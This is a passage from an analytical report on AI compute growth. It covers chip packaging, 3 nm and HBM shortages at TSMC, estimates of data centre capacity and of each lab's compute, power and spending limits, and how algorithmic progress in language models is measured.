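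Memory contributed little to the gap, since spending on HBM grew almost as fast as computing power. The price per gigabyte differs between generations of HBM, so spending only roughly indicates how many gigabytes were bought.

Larger packages explain why a chip's speed can rise much faster than its speed per wafer. Blackwell's second processor die adds speed but also takes up more of the packaging wafer. TSMC measures packages in reticles, one reticle being the largest area a lithography machine can print in a single exposure. In *台积电法说会*, 张's Chinese transcript of TSMC's October 2026 call, Wei describes packages of 5 reticles in mass production and versions of 9 and 14 reticles in development. A 14-reticle package would occupy nearly three times the area of today's largest.

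Big rectangles also waste space at the edge of a round wafer. TSMC is developing a successor to CoWoS that uses rectangular panels, but TrendForce reports that it won't reach full-scale production until 2028 or 2029. Until then, a forecast in wafers is a poor guide to the number of chips unless it also gives the chip size.

These figures allow a rough test of whether packaging can support the recent sales growth of 2.5 times a year. If CoWoS capacity grows 1.9 times in 2026, computing power per wafer has to rise about 1.35 times, which is less than it rose in 2025. In 2027, it would have to rise a further 1.6 times if capacity reaches 200,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, or 1.3 times if it reaches 250,000. At the lower target, the trend could continue only if computing power per wafer improves more than it did in 2025 or outside packagers take on more work.

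### The shortage moves to 3 nm logic

There was less spare capacity for AI chips than their small share of logic wafers suggested, because that share combined 3 nm and 5 nm wafers. Most AI chips sold in 2025 used the 5 nm family. In 2026 Nvidia began moving to 3 nm with Rubin and Amazon with Trainium3, joining Google and AMD, which had already switched. All the main designers then needed 3 nm wafers at the same time, and Nvidia also needed them for its new central processors and networking chips.

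In SemiAnalysis's *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) called 3 nm wafers one of the biggest constraints, if not the biggest. They estimated in March that AI would use just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and 86% in 2027. Smartphones were the main source of wafers that AI could still take over. Shifting a quarter of the 437,000 smartphone wafers planned for 2026 to AI would allow about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more TPUv7s, if enough memory and packaging were available.

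Chiam and colleagues described CoWoS capacity as limited but easing, though TSMC's statements suggest it had not eased much by the summer. Asked in July about a competing Intel technology, Wei said TSMC's packaging capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth", and he welcomed alternatives because they would help TSMC sell more wafers. His reasoning makes sense only if some customers could get more logic than they could package. For other customers, logic may have been the limit, since chips differ in how much of each component they need. By September, Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reported shortages of all three.

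Memory is a different kind of limit because AI competes for it with nearly every other electronic device. According to Chiam and colleagues, a gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of ordinary memory, and the ratio is approaching four with HBM4, the new generation. They estimated that a 10% fall in shipments of phones, computers and other consumer devices would free only about 3% of the world's memory. A 25% fall would free about 7%, which in bits equals nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. However, manufacturers would have to convert that capacity to HBM, and it would then produce far fewer bits.

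Equipment supply has become a concern more recently. In July, TSMC's finance chief expected no bottleneck in the company's expansion plans. In October, according to 张's transcript, he said equipment supply was tight but that TSMC had prepared with its suppliers well in advance. TSMC kept its investment budget unchanged, so there is no sign yet that equipment shortages have forced it to cut its plans.

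Reports of the October call differ on the outlook for supply. 박 reports that TSMC expects supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. 郑 (2026), in *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*, reports that Wei could not judge whether the gap between supply and demand would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded. *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reports that advanced capacity was still short of demand on 23 November. TSMC benefits when investors believe that demand is strong, but it is also spending tens of billions of dollars on the assumption that it is.

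### Prices and lead times

Wei said in July that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices, because its customers could not survive that. A logic shortage therefore mostly affects how many wafers each customer gets, rather than the price. AI companies still do well when TSMC allocates wafers this way, because they buy large dies and expensive packaging and account for most of its growth.

Packaging is too small a part of an AI chip's price for its cost to restrain demand. In October, Tom's Hardware relayed an unconfirmed report that TSMC was considering raising CoWoS prices by up to 20% (*TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*). By Epoch AI's estimates, the four designers spent $8.3 billion on CoWoS in 2025, about 4% of what buyers paid for AI chips that year. A 20% increase would therefore add less than 1% to the price of a chip, even if designers passed on all of it.

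HBM costs nearly four times as much as CoWoS, so its price matters more. Doubling the price of HBM would add about 16% to the cost of AI chips at 2025 spending levels and slow the improvement in price-performance. Buyers may also have to pay higher prices to get more HBM. Chiam and colleagues found that ordinary memory had become about as profitable as HBM, or more so, which removed manufacturers' reason to switch capacity to HBM. They expected the effect to become clearer in the price negotiations for 2027.

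Manufacturers can redirect existing capacity within months in response to prices, but adding capacity takes longer. Packaging tools take at least seven to nine months to arrive, according to equipment makers cited by 东方财富网. A new advanced logic factory usually takes two to three years from the start of construction to volume production. This difference helps explain why CoWoS capacity could grow almost fivefold in two years, and why a logic shortage may last longer than the packaging shortage of 2024. TSMC cannot install more 3 nm machines until it has more cleanroom space, and Chiam and colleagues expected supply to remain short for two years.

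New factories could start to ease the shortage in 2027. According to 张's transcript, TSMC plans to start 3 nm production at a new factory in Tainan in the first half of 2027, at its second Arizona factory in the third quarter of 2027, and at another Tainan factory in the first half of 2028. A factory in Japan should follow in 2028. The Arizona building was already complete in October 2026, but installing the machines and starting production will take most of another year. Meanwhile, TSMC is converting 5 nm machines to 3 nm and moving work between factories.

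These delays smooth the trend in the short run. A surge in orders during 2027 would lengthen queues and raise memory prices long before it produced many more chips. If orders fell, TSMC would still have the factories it had started building, and unfilled demand could keep them busy for a while. The delays can also produce a shortage years after the decisions that caused it. The AI boom began in late 2022, but Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC's investment did not pass its previous peak until 2025.

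Growth could slow more sharply once AI chips have no more capacity to take from other products. If AI's share of 3 nm wafers rises from 60% to 86% in 2027, that shift alone will multiply its supply by 1.4, on top of whatever new factories add. Going from 86% to 100% would multiply it by only another 1.16. After that, AI chip output could grow only as fast as TSMC adds advanced capacity and designers get more computing power from each wafer. Some of that capacity can come from newer processes. TSMC expects to more than double its 2 nm capacity in 2027, although phones will use much of it. AI chips already used about 97% of HBM supply at the end of 2025, so almost all further growth there has to come from new production.

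## Data centre capacity and who uses it

AI chips cannot be used until they are installed in a data centre with enough electricity and cooling. Few owners publish how many chips they run, so researchers estimate installed capacity using satellite images and permits for individual sites, or electricity use and spending for whole companies.

### Measuring a data centre from outside

Epoch AI recognises AI data centres in satellite images by their rows of cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation. Warehouses and factories can be just as large but rarely have all three.

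The cooling units also give a rough idea of how much computing equipment is inside, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Epoch AI counts the units and their fans, estimates the capacity of each from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, and calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

IT power is the most electricity the computing equipment can draw. The overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Facility power also includes cooling and is usually 20% to 50% higher than IT power.

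Epoch AI's model gives a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW) for a Google building in Omaha with seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans. The cooling water flow listed in a permit implies almost exactly the same capacity. Most estimates are less precise. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power figures to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. In tests against other evidence, the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference values, but Epoch AI had tuned the model on that same evidence, so the range probably understates the error. Misidentifying the equipment can cause larger errors. When researchers mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they got 1.5 gigawatts (GW), far too much for a building of that size.

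Permits for backup generators can show how large a data centre will be before construction starts. Diesel generators pollute the air, so US developers normally need a permit that lists the number of generators and their power. Backup capacity often matches the site's peak demand, but the largest AI sites increasingly install much less. Plans also change after permits are issued, and some local governments don't put permits online.

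Company statements can be precise about chips and power, but they can also report construction progress before it has happened. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images of a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. Khazna announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete, but an image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna first promised that the site would be operating by the third quarter of 2025, then moved the first phase to December 2026.

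Combining sources narrows the range of estimates for a data centre's power. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building, from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW.

Converting a data centre's power into H100e requires knowing which chips it contains. Where the owner has not disclosed them, Epoch AI assumes the types the owner was buying one quarter earlier. This assumption matters a lot because chips differ in how many H100e they provide per megawatt. By Epoch AI's figures for late November 2026, Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana had the most IT power, 1,037 MW, and 818,000 H100e. Colossus 2, SpaceX's site in Memphis, had 946 MW but 1,112,000 H100e. That is about 790 H100e per megawatt for Amazon's own Trainium2 chips and 1,180 for SpaceX's newer Nvidia chips.

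The database then covered 96 sites with 15.1 GW of IT power. Epoch AI estimates that it includes 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. In March 2026 it covered only 26%, so growth in the database's total partly comes from finding more sites. Many sites under 100 MW are still missing. Amazon's standard buildings can hold tens of thousands of chips but are hard to measure because they have no obvious fans outside.

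Even a perfect measurement of a site's capacity does not show how much of it is used or by whom. Average electricity consumption is typically 60% to 80% of capacity, and images cannot show which company is renting the chips.

### The delay between sale and use

Sales figures run ahead of installed capacity. Nvidia and other vendors record revenue on delivery, and the buyer may be a server assembler rather than a data centre owner. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, disclosed in May 2025 that it took about three months to install new hardware. By late 2025 it had cut this to weeks. Technical faults can also cause delays across the industry. In early 2025, overheating racks held up many installations of Nvidia's GB200 for months.

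Epoch AI assumes a delay of half a quarter to two quarters between the sale of a chip and its operation, though it acknowledges that detailed evidence is lacking. Because the stock of chips grows so fast, this delay makes a large difference to how much is running. Of the 20 million H100e that companies had sold by the end of 2025, about 16 million were running if the delay was one quarter, and about 12 million if it was two. A constant delay lowers installed capacity at any date but doesn't change its long-run growth rate.

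Assuming the same delay between sale and use for every chip can distort estimates of how many chips are running. Suppose two-thirds of chips wait a year and the rest start immediately, while cumulative sales triple each year. Then 56% of all chips sold so far are running. These are the third that started immediately and, of the remaining two-thirds, the third that were sold at least a year ago. Applying a one-year delay to every chip would give 33%.

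Buyers will eventually stop ordering chips they cannot install, which limits how many can pile up in storage. Strong sales are therefore evidence that installation was keeping up with deliveries not long before.

### How fast the largest systems have grown

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) provides the longest record of large AI systems, using public data on 500 systems from 2019 to early 2025. Each system stood on one campus, used AI chips and had at least 1% of the performance of the leading system of its time. The paper fits trends to the 57 systems that were among the world's ten fastest when they began operating.

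| Property of the leading systems | Growth a year |
|---|---|
| Computing speed, 16-bit | 2.5× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× |
| Power needed | 2.0× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× |
| Hardware cost | 1.9× |

Companies' systems grew by a factor of 2.7 a year, while those of governments and universities grew by a factor of 1.9. Companies' share of the total capacity in the data rose from about 40% to 80%.

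The data cover only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity and about half of the systems behind the 25 largest training runs. The measured growth rate also depends on the starting date, because some government supercomputers in 2017 and 2018 were far above the later trend line. One of them, Summit, was still the fastest AI system in January 2019. In March 2025 the fastest was xAI's Colossus, at just over 50 times Summit's speed, so the top speed had grown by a factor of only about 1.9 a year.

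The computing capacity of the largest single site has risen faster since August 2024. Epoch AI found that it has doubled every seven months, which is a 3.3-fold increase each year.

| Date | Largest site | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 80,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
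| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,112,000 |

The fit has only ten data points, each with an uncertain size and date. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and dates 1,000 times, most results showed growth of between 2.3 and 5.1 times a year. That range includes Pilz and colleagues' figure of 2.5, so the two studies are weak evidence that growth has sped up. The studies also use different measures. The leading company systems in the older study grew 3.0 times a year when measured by the highest speed their chips offer in any suitable number format.

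Electricity use has grown more slowly than computing capacity. The record for IT power at a single site doubles every ten months, or grows 2.3 times a year, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the 3.3-fold annual growth in computing capacity by 2.3 implies that computing per watt improves about 1.4 times a year. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* gives a similar rate for improvements in hardware efficiency, roughly 40% a year.

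In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. It projected 3.7 million H100e at Meta's Hyperion site in January 2028, compared with about 5 million on the fitted line. Total capacity can still grow during a pause in the record, because owners are expanding dozens of smaller sites. The largest site may not be the largest training system, because several tenants can share one site and a developer can connect several sites for one training run.

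### Who owns the chips and who uses them

The five hyperscalers, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI calculated these shares from its records of chip purchases, which do not cover every owner. Over those seven quarters, the hyperscalers' compute grew only about 13% more than the world's total.

Chip ownership is a poor guide to how much compute each AI lab uses, so estimates of use need other evidence. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, mostly from hyperscalers, while Google and Meta use many of their chips for advertising and other services.

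OpenAI is the easiest case, because it has disclosed the total power of the data centres it uses: 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW a year later and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into chips as follows:

1. Interpret the power figure. It probably means IT power, but Epoch AI allows a 10% chance that it means facility power. After this and other adjustments, the median is 1,950 MW.
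2. Estimate the mix of chips. OpenAI mainly rents Nvidia chips on long contracts, so its additions each year should resemble Nvidia's sales about a quarter earlier. That gives about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell.
3. Find the power per chip. An H100 with its share of the server draws 1,275 watts, and a GB200 draws 1,833. Other computing equipment adds 14%, for totals of 1,453 and 2,090 watts.
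4. Convert to H100e. Together, 1.48 Hoppers and one Blackwell draw 4.24 kilowatts and provide 4.01 H100e, or about 945 H100e per megawatt.

Multiplying 945 H100e per MW by 1,950 MW gives 1.84 million H100e. Epoch AI's full model, which also includes older A100 chips and treats the GB300 separately, gives 1.74 million, with a 90% interval of 1.25 million to 2.19 million.

| End of year | Disclosed power | Estimated H100e |
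|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 GW | 103,000 |
| 2024 | 0.6 GW | 386,000 |
| 2025 | 1.9 GW | 1,743,000 |

Over two years, OpenAI's power capacity grew by a factor of 9.5. Its computing capacity grew faster, by a factor of about 17, because newer chips do more per watt. The growth in 2024 is less certain because OpenAI rounded its figures to the nearest 0.1 GW, so its power capacity could have grown by a factor of anywhere from 2.2 to 4.3 that year.

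Reported spending provides a check on the power-based estimates of OpenAI's capacity. OpenAI spent $16.3 billion on cloud compute in 2025, and dividing its spending rate at the end of the year by typical rental prices gives 1.64 million H100e, close to the power-based estimate. The same method gives 506,000 H100e for the end of 2024, however, which is about 30% more than the power-based estimate. Estimated growth in OpenAI's capacity during 2025 is therefore 4.5-fold based on power but only 3.2-fold based on spending.

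### Five labs with less than half the world's compute

For other labs the evidence is weaker. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Lab | H100e, median | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
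| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | A memo by OpenAI |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements about chips |

In a memo for investors, OpenAI put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 GW, about three-quarters of OpenAI's own. Yet Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on compute in 2025. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year or paid less for Amazon's and Google's chips. Because the memo comes from a competitor, Epoch AI uses a wide range for Anthropic's capacity.

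Epoch AI's estimate of DeepMind's compute starts with the 5 million H100e that Google owned. It assumes that 69% of these were running and that DeepMind used 46% of the running chips. Google's finance chief has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, but the split within each half is largely guesswork. The estimate for Meta is uncertain for a similar reason, because the systems that choose posts and advertisements may take about half of its chips.

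The median estimates for the five labs add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of the 16 million running worldwide if installation takes one quarter. This fits the conclusion of Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the labs probably used less than half of the world's AI compute. With a two-quarter delay, the world total falls to 12 million, but the estimates for DeepMind and Meta also fall, so the labs' share rises only to about 47%. With a one-quarter delay, the share would be 55% if every lab were at the top of its interval.

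Much of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller developers of language models, to companies that run models with freely downloadable parameters, and to recommendation, image, video and biology systems. Cloud companies also use their own chips to sell access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and counting all of that compute as the labs' could raise their share by up to 5 percentage points.

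### Experiments, final training runs and inference

Only a small part of an AI lab's compute goes into the training runs that produce released models. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, of which about $500 million paid for final training runs. The rest went on experiments, basic research and generating artificial training data. OpenAI's total cloud bill was $6.8 billion, which left roughly $2 billion for inference.

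The 10% share depends on what counts as a final run. Epoch AI included only the run that produced each released version, not the earlier trial runs that developers use to find problems. It also had to estimate the cost of each run. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, with about $8 billion, or roughly 900,000 H100e, going to research.

Final training runs are small relative to a lab's capacity. The largest known run, Grok 4, took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. OpenAI's 1.74 million H100e, running at 40% of their peak 8-bit speed, could perform about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and would finish that much work in a little over four days. No lab could devote every chip to one run, since the chips are in different places and many are serving users. But the comparison suggests that, for a while, a lab can increase the size of its final runs much faster than its total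 capacity grows, by taking compute from other uses.

Pilz and colleagues found similar spare capacity in individual systems. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company systems were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs required. The required speed grew by a factor of 3.4 a year and the systems' speed by a factor of 3.0, but the difference was not statistically significant. The length of training runs also grew by a factor of 1.4 a year, so the compute used in the largest runs grew by a factor of about 4.8 a year (3.4 × 1.4). This is close to Epoch AI's estimate that the training compute of frontier language models has grown by a factor of about 5 a year since 2020 (90% interval: 4 to 6).

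### Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5

The 5-times trend describes the largest training runs, which do not always produce the best models. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many tasks, such as coding and search, but probably used less training compute.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop to a change in post-training, the stage that follows pretraining. Developers had typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From late 2024 they learned to train "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and extra post-training became unusually valuable. By Epoch AI's rough estimate, the new techniques could match a model's performance with a tenth of the pretraining compute. Pretraining that had cost $200 million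 might then cost only $20 million, with post-training still at $2 million.

OpenAI could in principle have applied the same techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. That would have required more experiments, time and high-quality training tasks, while competitors were releasing strong models. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic. If GPT-5 had continued the hundredfold increases of earlier GPT generations, its pretraining would have taken about 10²⁷ FLOP.

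GPT-5 fit a wider pattern. According to Epoch AI, most leading models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Growth of 5 times a year would have meant a 56-fold increase over that period. OpenAI's total spending on research compute kept rising, however, so GPT-5 probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included.

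Shifting to post-training should reduce training compute only temporarily. By one estimate, post-training compute is growing tenfold every four months. If it started at 1% of pretraining compute, it would match pretraining in eight months, and further growth would then raise total training compute substantially. Epoch AI therefore expected GPT-6 to use more training compute than GPT-4.5. In May 2026, Epoch AI had only limited data on closed models released after early 2025, so there is little public evidence on whether the old trend has resumed.

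### How long the labs can outgrow the world

OpenAI and Anthropic can increase their compute faster than the world does only while there are other users to outbid. Epoch AI illustrates this with two labs that together hold 20% of the world's AI compute. Their capacity grows 4 times a year and the world's grows 3 times. After t years their share is:

share = 20% × (4/3)ᵗ

The share doubles in about 2.4 years (ln 2 / ln (4/3) = 0.693 / 0.288), which Epoch AI rounds to 2.5. It reaches 80% after 4.8 years.

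The labs would run into difficulty well before their share reached 80%. To quadruple its capacity in a year, a lab must add three times what it has, while the world adds only twice what it has to triple its capacity. Labs with 20% of the world's stock therefore need 30% of the year's new chips. With 40% of the stock they need 60%, and with two-thirds they need all of them. The table shows how the timing changes with the growth rates, starting from a 20% share in each case.

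| Labs' growth a year | World's growth a year | Share reaches 40% after | Share at which labs need every new chip | Reached after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4× | 3× | 2.4 years | 67% | 4.2 years |
| 4× | 2.5× | 1.5 years | 50% | 1.9 years |
| 3.5× | 2.5× | 2.1 years | 60% | 3.3 years |
| 3× | 2.5× | 3.8 years | 75% | 7.3 years |

The starting share is realistic. The medians for OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2025 add up to 2.9 million H100e, or 18% of 16 million.

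The growth rates now look a little high. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that quarterly chip sales are growing about 2.5 times a year, so the world's stock will grow at close to that rate in 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute is growing 4 times a year at Anthropic and 3 times at OpenAI, an average of 3.4 times when weighted by the labs' capacity. Better chips should make capacity grow faster than spending, but GPU rental prices rose about 30% in the first months of 2026. The row with growth rates of 3.5 and 2.5 times a year is therefore the closest to recent evidence, and it puts the limit in early 2029.

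Labs can also take over chips that others already use. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, about 280,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Such deals let one lab grow without any new chips, but this one left SpaceXAI with less capacity for its own models.

### Capital spending and electricity

Once the labs reach the limit, they could keep their pace only if world capacity grew faster. Arnold (2026), in *AI data center build advances at full speed*, expects the 14 largest listed data centre operators to invest close to $750 billion in 2026, up from a little under $450 billion in 2025. At the average improvement in price-performance, this increase of about 1.7 times is enough to sustain the recent growth in chip sales.

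Growth of 4 times a year would require spending to grow about 2.7 times a year. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers plausible, spending would reach $2.7 trillion in 2028 and more than $7 trillion in 2029. A trillion dollars is already almost 1% of the world's annual output, so Epoch AI thinks spending could grow this fast only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

Even the present rate strains the hyperscalers' finances. In June 2026, Epoch AI projected that their capital spending would exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. They would then need borrowing, outside investors or cash reserves to fund further increases. However, a later Epoch AI study of Anthropic found that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to expansion.

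Electricity may be a tighter limit. OpenAI and Anthropic together had about 3.3 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. If their compute grows 4 times a year and computing per watt improves 1.4 times a year, their power needs will grow about 2.9 times a year, reaching 27 GW at the end of 2027. Arnold reports that developers had just over 23 GW of data centre capacity under construction worldwide in September 2025, including sites not meant for AI. Builders can finish a large AI site in under two years, so projects started later could still add capacity by the end of 2027, but the two labs would need to secure a very large share of the total.

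OpenAI's own plans imply somewhat slower growth. It forecast a "low double-digit" number of gigawatts for 2027. If that means 12 GW, its power capacity will grow 2.5-fold a year and its computing capacity about 3.5-fold.

Spreading one training run across several sites, which Pilz and colleagues expect to become more common, would ease the shortage of power at any single location but would not reduce the total power needed. Modern Power Systems' *Huge growth in power needed for AI model training* reports a forecast by Epoch AI and EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, that AI capacity in the United States could exceed 50 GW by 2030. If OpenAI and Anthropic both kept growing at OpenAI's planned rate, the two labs alone would need 50 GW by the end of 2028.

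## Algorithmic efficiency, estimated from past models

Researchers measure improvements in training methods as a residual, because they cannot count them directly as they can chips and tokens. They record the performance, compute, training data and release date of past models, then fit a formula to these records. If newer models do better than older ones with the same compute and data, the researchers credit the difference to algorithmic progress. Economists measure productivity in a similar way, as the growth in output that extra labour and capital cannot explain. In both cases, the residual also includes the effects of anything the researchers left out or measured badly.

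### From a fixed target to a fitted formula

Hernandez and Brown (2020) conducted the earliest study of this kind in deep learning, *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, without using a formula. They re-implemented later image classifiers to find how little compute was needed to match AlexNet's 2012 accuracy on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. By 2019, this took 44 times less compute than in 2012, a halving about every 16 months.

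The measured rate of progress depends on which fixed target researchers choose. Old methods may need only modestly more compute to reach an easy target but enormously more to reach a hard one, so progress looks faster when the target is harder. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022), in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*, calculated that this choice alone could change Hernandez and Brown's rate by a factor of about ten. They instead fitted a single formula to many image models and found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, with a 95% interval of 4 to 25 months.

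Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, did the same for text. They gathered more than 400 language models from about 200 papers, including 25 models that they tested themselves. All had a measured loss on one of three standard collections of Wikipedia and newspaper text. About 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023, came with a known date, size and amount of training data. The researchers started from the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues and let both of its penalties shrink with time:

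L = (A / N^α) × e^(−a(Y − Y₀)) + (B / D^β) × e^(−b(Y − Y₀))

As before, L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. Y is the publication date and Y₀ a reference year. The new constants a and b are the rates at which better methods reduce the loss caused by limited model size and limited data, respectively. The formula omits E, the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the data were too noisy to estimate it.

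One year of progress at these rates has the same effect on loss as multiplying the parameters by e^(a/α) and the data by e^(b/β). Compute is proportional to N × D, so effective compute grows by the product of the two, and its doubling time in years is:

ln 2 / (a/α + b/β)

If better methods doubled effective parameters every 24 months and effective data every 12 months, for example, effective compute would double every 8 months.

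Ho and colleagues tried about 90 versions of the formula and judged each by how well it predicted models left out of the fit. Their preferred version gives a doubling time of 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is equivalent to efficiency growing 2.7-fold a year (interval 1.8 to 6.3), which later writers usually round to 3. Pooling the ten best versions gives 7.8 months but widens the interval to between 1.5 and 17.6 months, so the choice of formula adds considerable uncertainty. Epoch AI has since reported a bug in the code, which changed the results very little. It also reported an interval of 1.5- to 64-fold a year on updated data.

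The researchers also tested whether progress had sped up. Methods improved clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before it, but splitting the data at other years made little difference. With so few models, the test could have missed a moderate change.

### Scaling and algorithms in the same fit

Extending the trend from 2014 through 2023 gives about 14 halvings, or a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency. Training compute doubled about every six months over the same years, growing roughly a million-fold. Effective compute therefore grew about 22 billion-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute accounts for nearly 60% of this growth and better methods for the rest.

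Nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain. Ho and colleagues point out that their data include no comparison with even a 10,000-fold saving, since researchers in 2014 did not train models with anything like today's compute. Some old methods work well only at small scale, and some new ones help only at large scale, so a long extrapolation may not describe any real pair of models.

A different calculation takes pairs of actual models and divides the improvement from one to the other among factors such as added compute and better methods. Each factor's share depends on the order in which they are added, because adding compute first leaves less loss for better methods to remove. Ho and colleagues used Shapley values, a game theory technique that averages each factor's contribution over every possible order. The recurrent networks in the table, including the improved type called LSTM, are older designs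 that read text one token at a time. The transformer, introduced in 2017, is the design used in nearly all current language models.

| From | To | Larger models and more data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 59% | 41% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | Transformer (2018) | 67% | 33% |
| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 81% | 19% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-2 | 95% | 5% |
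| Transformer (2018) | Gopher | 87% | 13% |

Overall, scaling explains 60% to 95% of the improvement, and algorithms explain the rest. The share from algorithms has fallen over time, as developers began to scale up much faster around 2018. The estimated rate of algorithmic progress did not drop after the transformer appeared.

Two innovations are large enough to estimate separately. The transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7 (95% interval 3 to 46), equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. Chinchilla's rule for balancing model size and data reduces it by a factor of 2 to 4, which Epoch AI equates to 8 to 16 months. If both estimates are right, everything else, including better training data, accounts for the remaining factor of roughly 1,000 in the overall 22,000. The formula cannot separate better data from better methods, since cleaning up the text and improving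 the network both reduce the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss.

### Compute and methods rose together

The most serious doubt about these estimates is whether the fit can separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, since newer models usually have both. Statisticians call this an identification problem. If every model released in a given year used the same amount of compute, compute and release date would rise together, and a formula attributing all progress to compute would fit as well as one attributing it all to methods.

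A moderate error in the assumed effect of compute on capability can greatly change the estimated rate of algorithmic progress. Suppose capability rises by 1 point a year while training compute grows tenfold. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 0.5 points, better methods contributed the other 0.5, which is equivalent to another tenfold increase in compute each year. If it adds 0.8 points, methods contributed only 0.2, equivalent to 1.8 times more compute each year.

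Researchers can separate the effect of better methods from that of scale only because models of the same age vary in scale, and developers do not choose that scale at random. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that labs decide how much to scale after seeing how well their methods work in small tests. The fitted formula assumes that all labs have equally good methods at a given date, which can bias the estimate in either direction. If the labs with the best methods also collect the most data, the fit attributes some of the methods' effect to the data and understates progress. If labs with good methods scale less because they are already ahead, the fit overstates progress.

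Whitfill simulated the error using the dates and dataset sizes from Ho and colleagues' data. With true progress set at 45% a year, the fit gave 16.5% when the correlation between method quality and dataset size was 0.5, and 93% when it was −0.5. The exact figures depend on how much labs differ, which nobody knows.

To estimate the direction of the error, Whitfill compares values of β, which measures how strongly more data lowers loss. Experiments that hold the method fixed give about 0.37, while the fit to past models gave about 0.04. Since the rate of progress is b/β, a β nine times too low would make progress look nine times too fast. If the same held for model size, the doubling time would be about 6 years instead of 8 months. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument and notes that the two values could differ for many other reasons.

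Much of the gap probably arises because the experimental value describes only the part of the loss above E, whereas the formula of Ho and colleagues leaves out E and so describes the total loss. For a model with 1 billion parameters and 10 billion training tokens, the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues refitted imply that 1% more data lowers the data penalty by 0.37% but the total loss by only 0.06%. A value close to 0.04 can therefore appear without any selection bias. Leaving out E also reduces the measured effect of time, so the ratio b/β may still be about right, and Ho and colleagues found that including E made no practical difference to their doubling times. The ninefold correction is likely too large, but the general objection is still valid.

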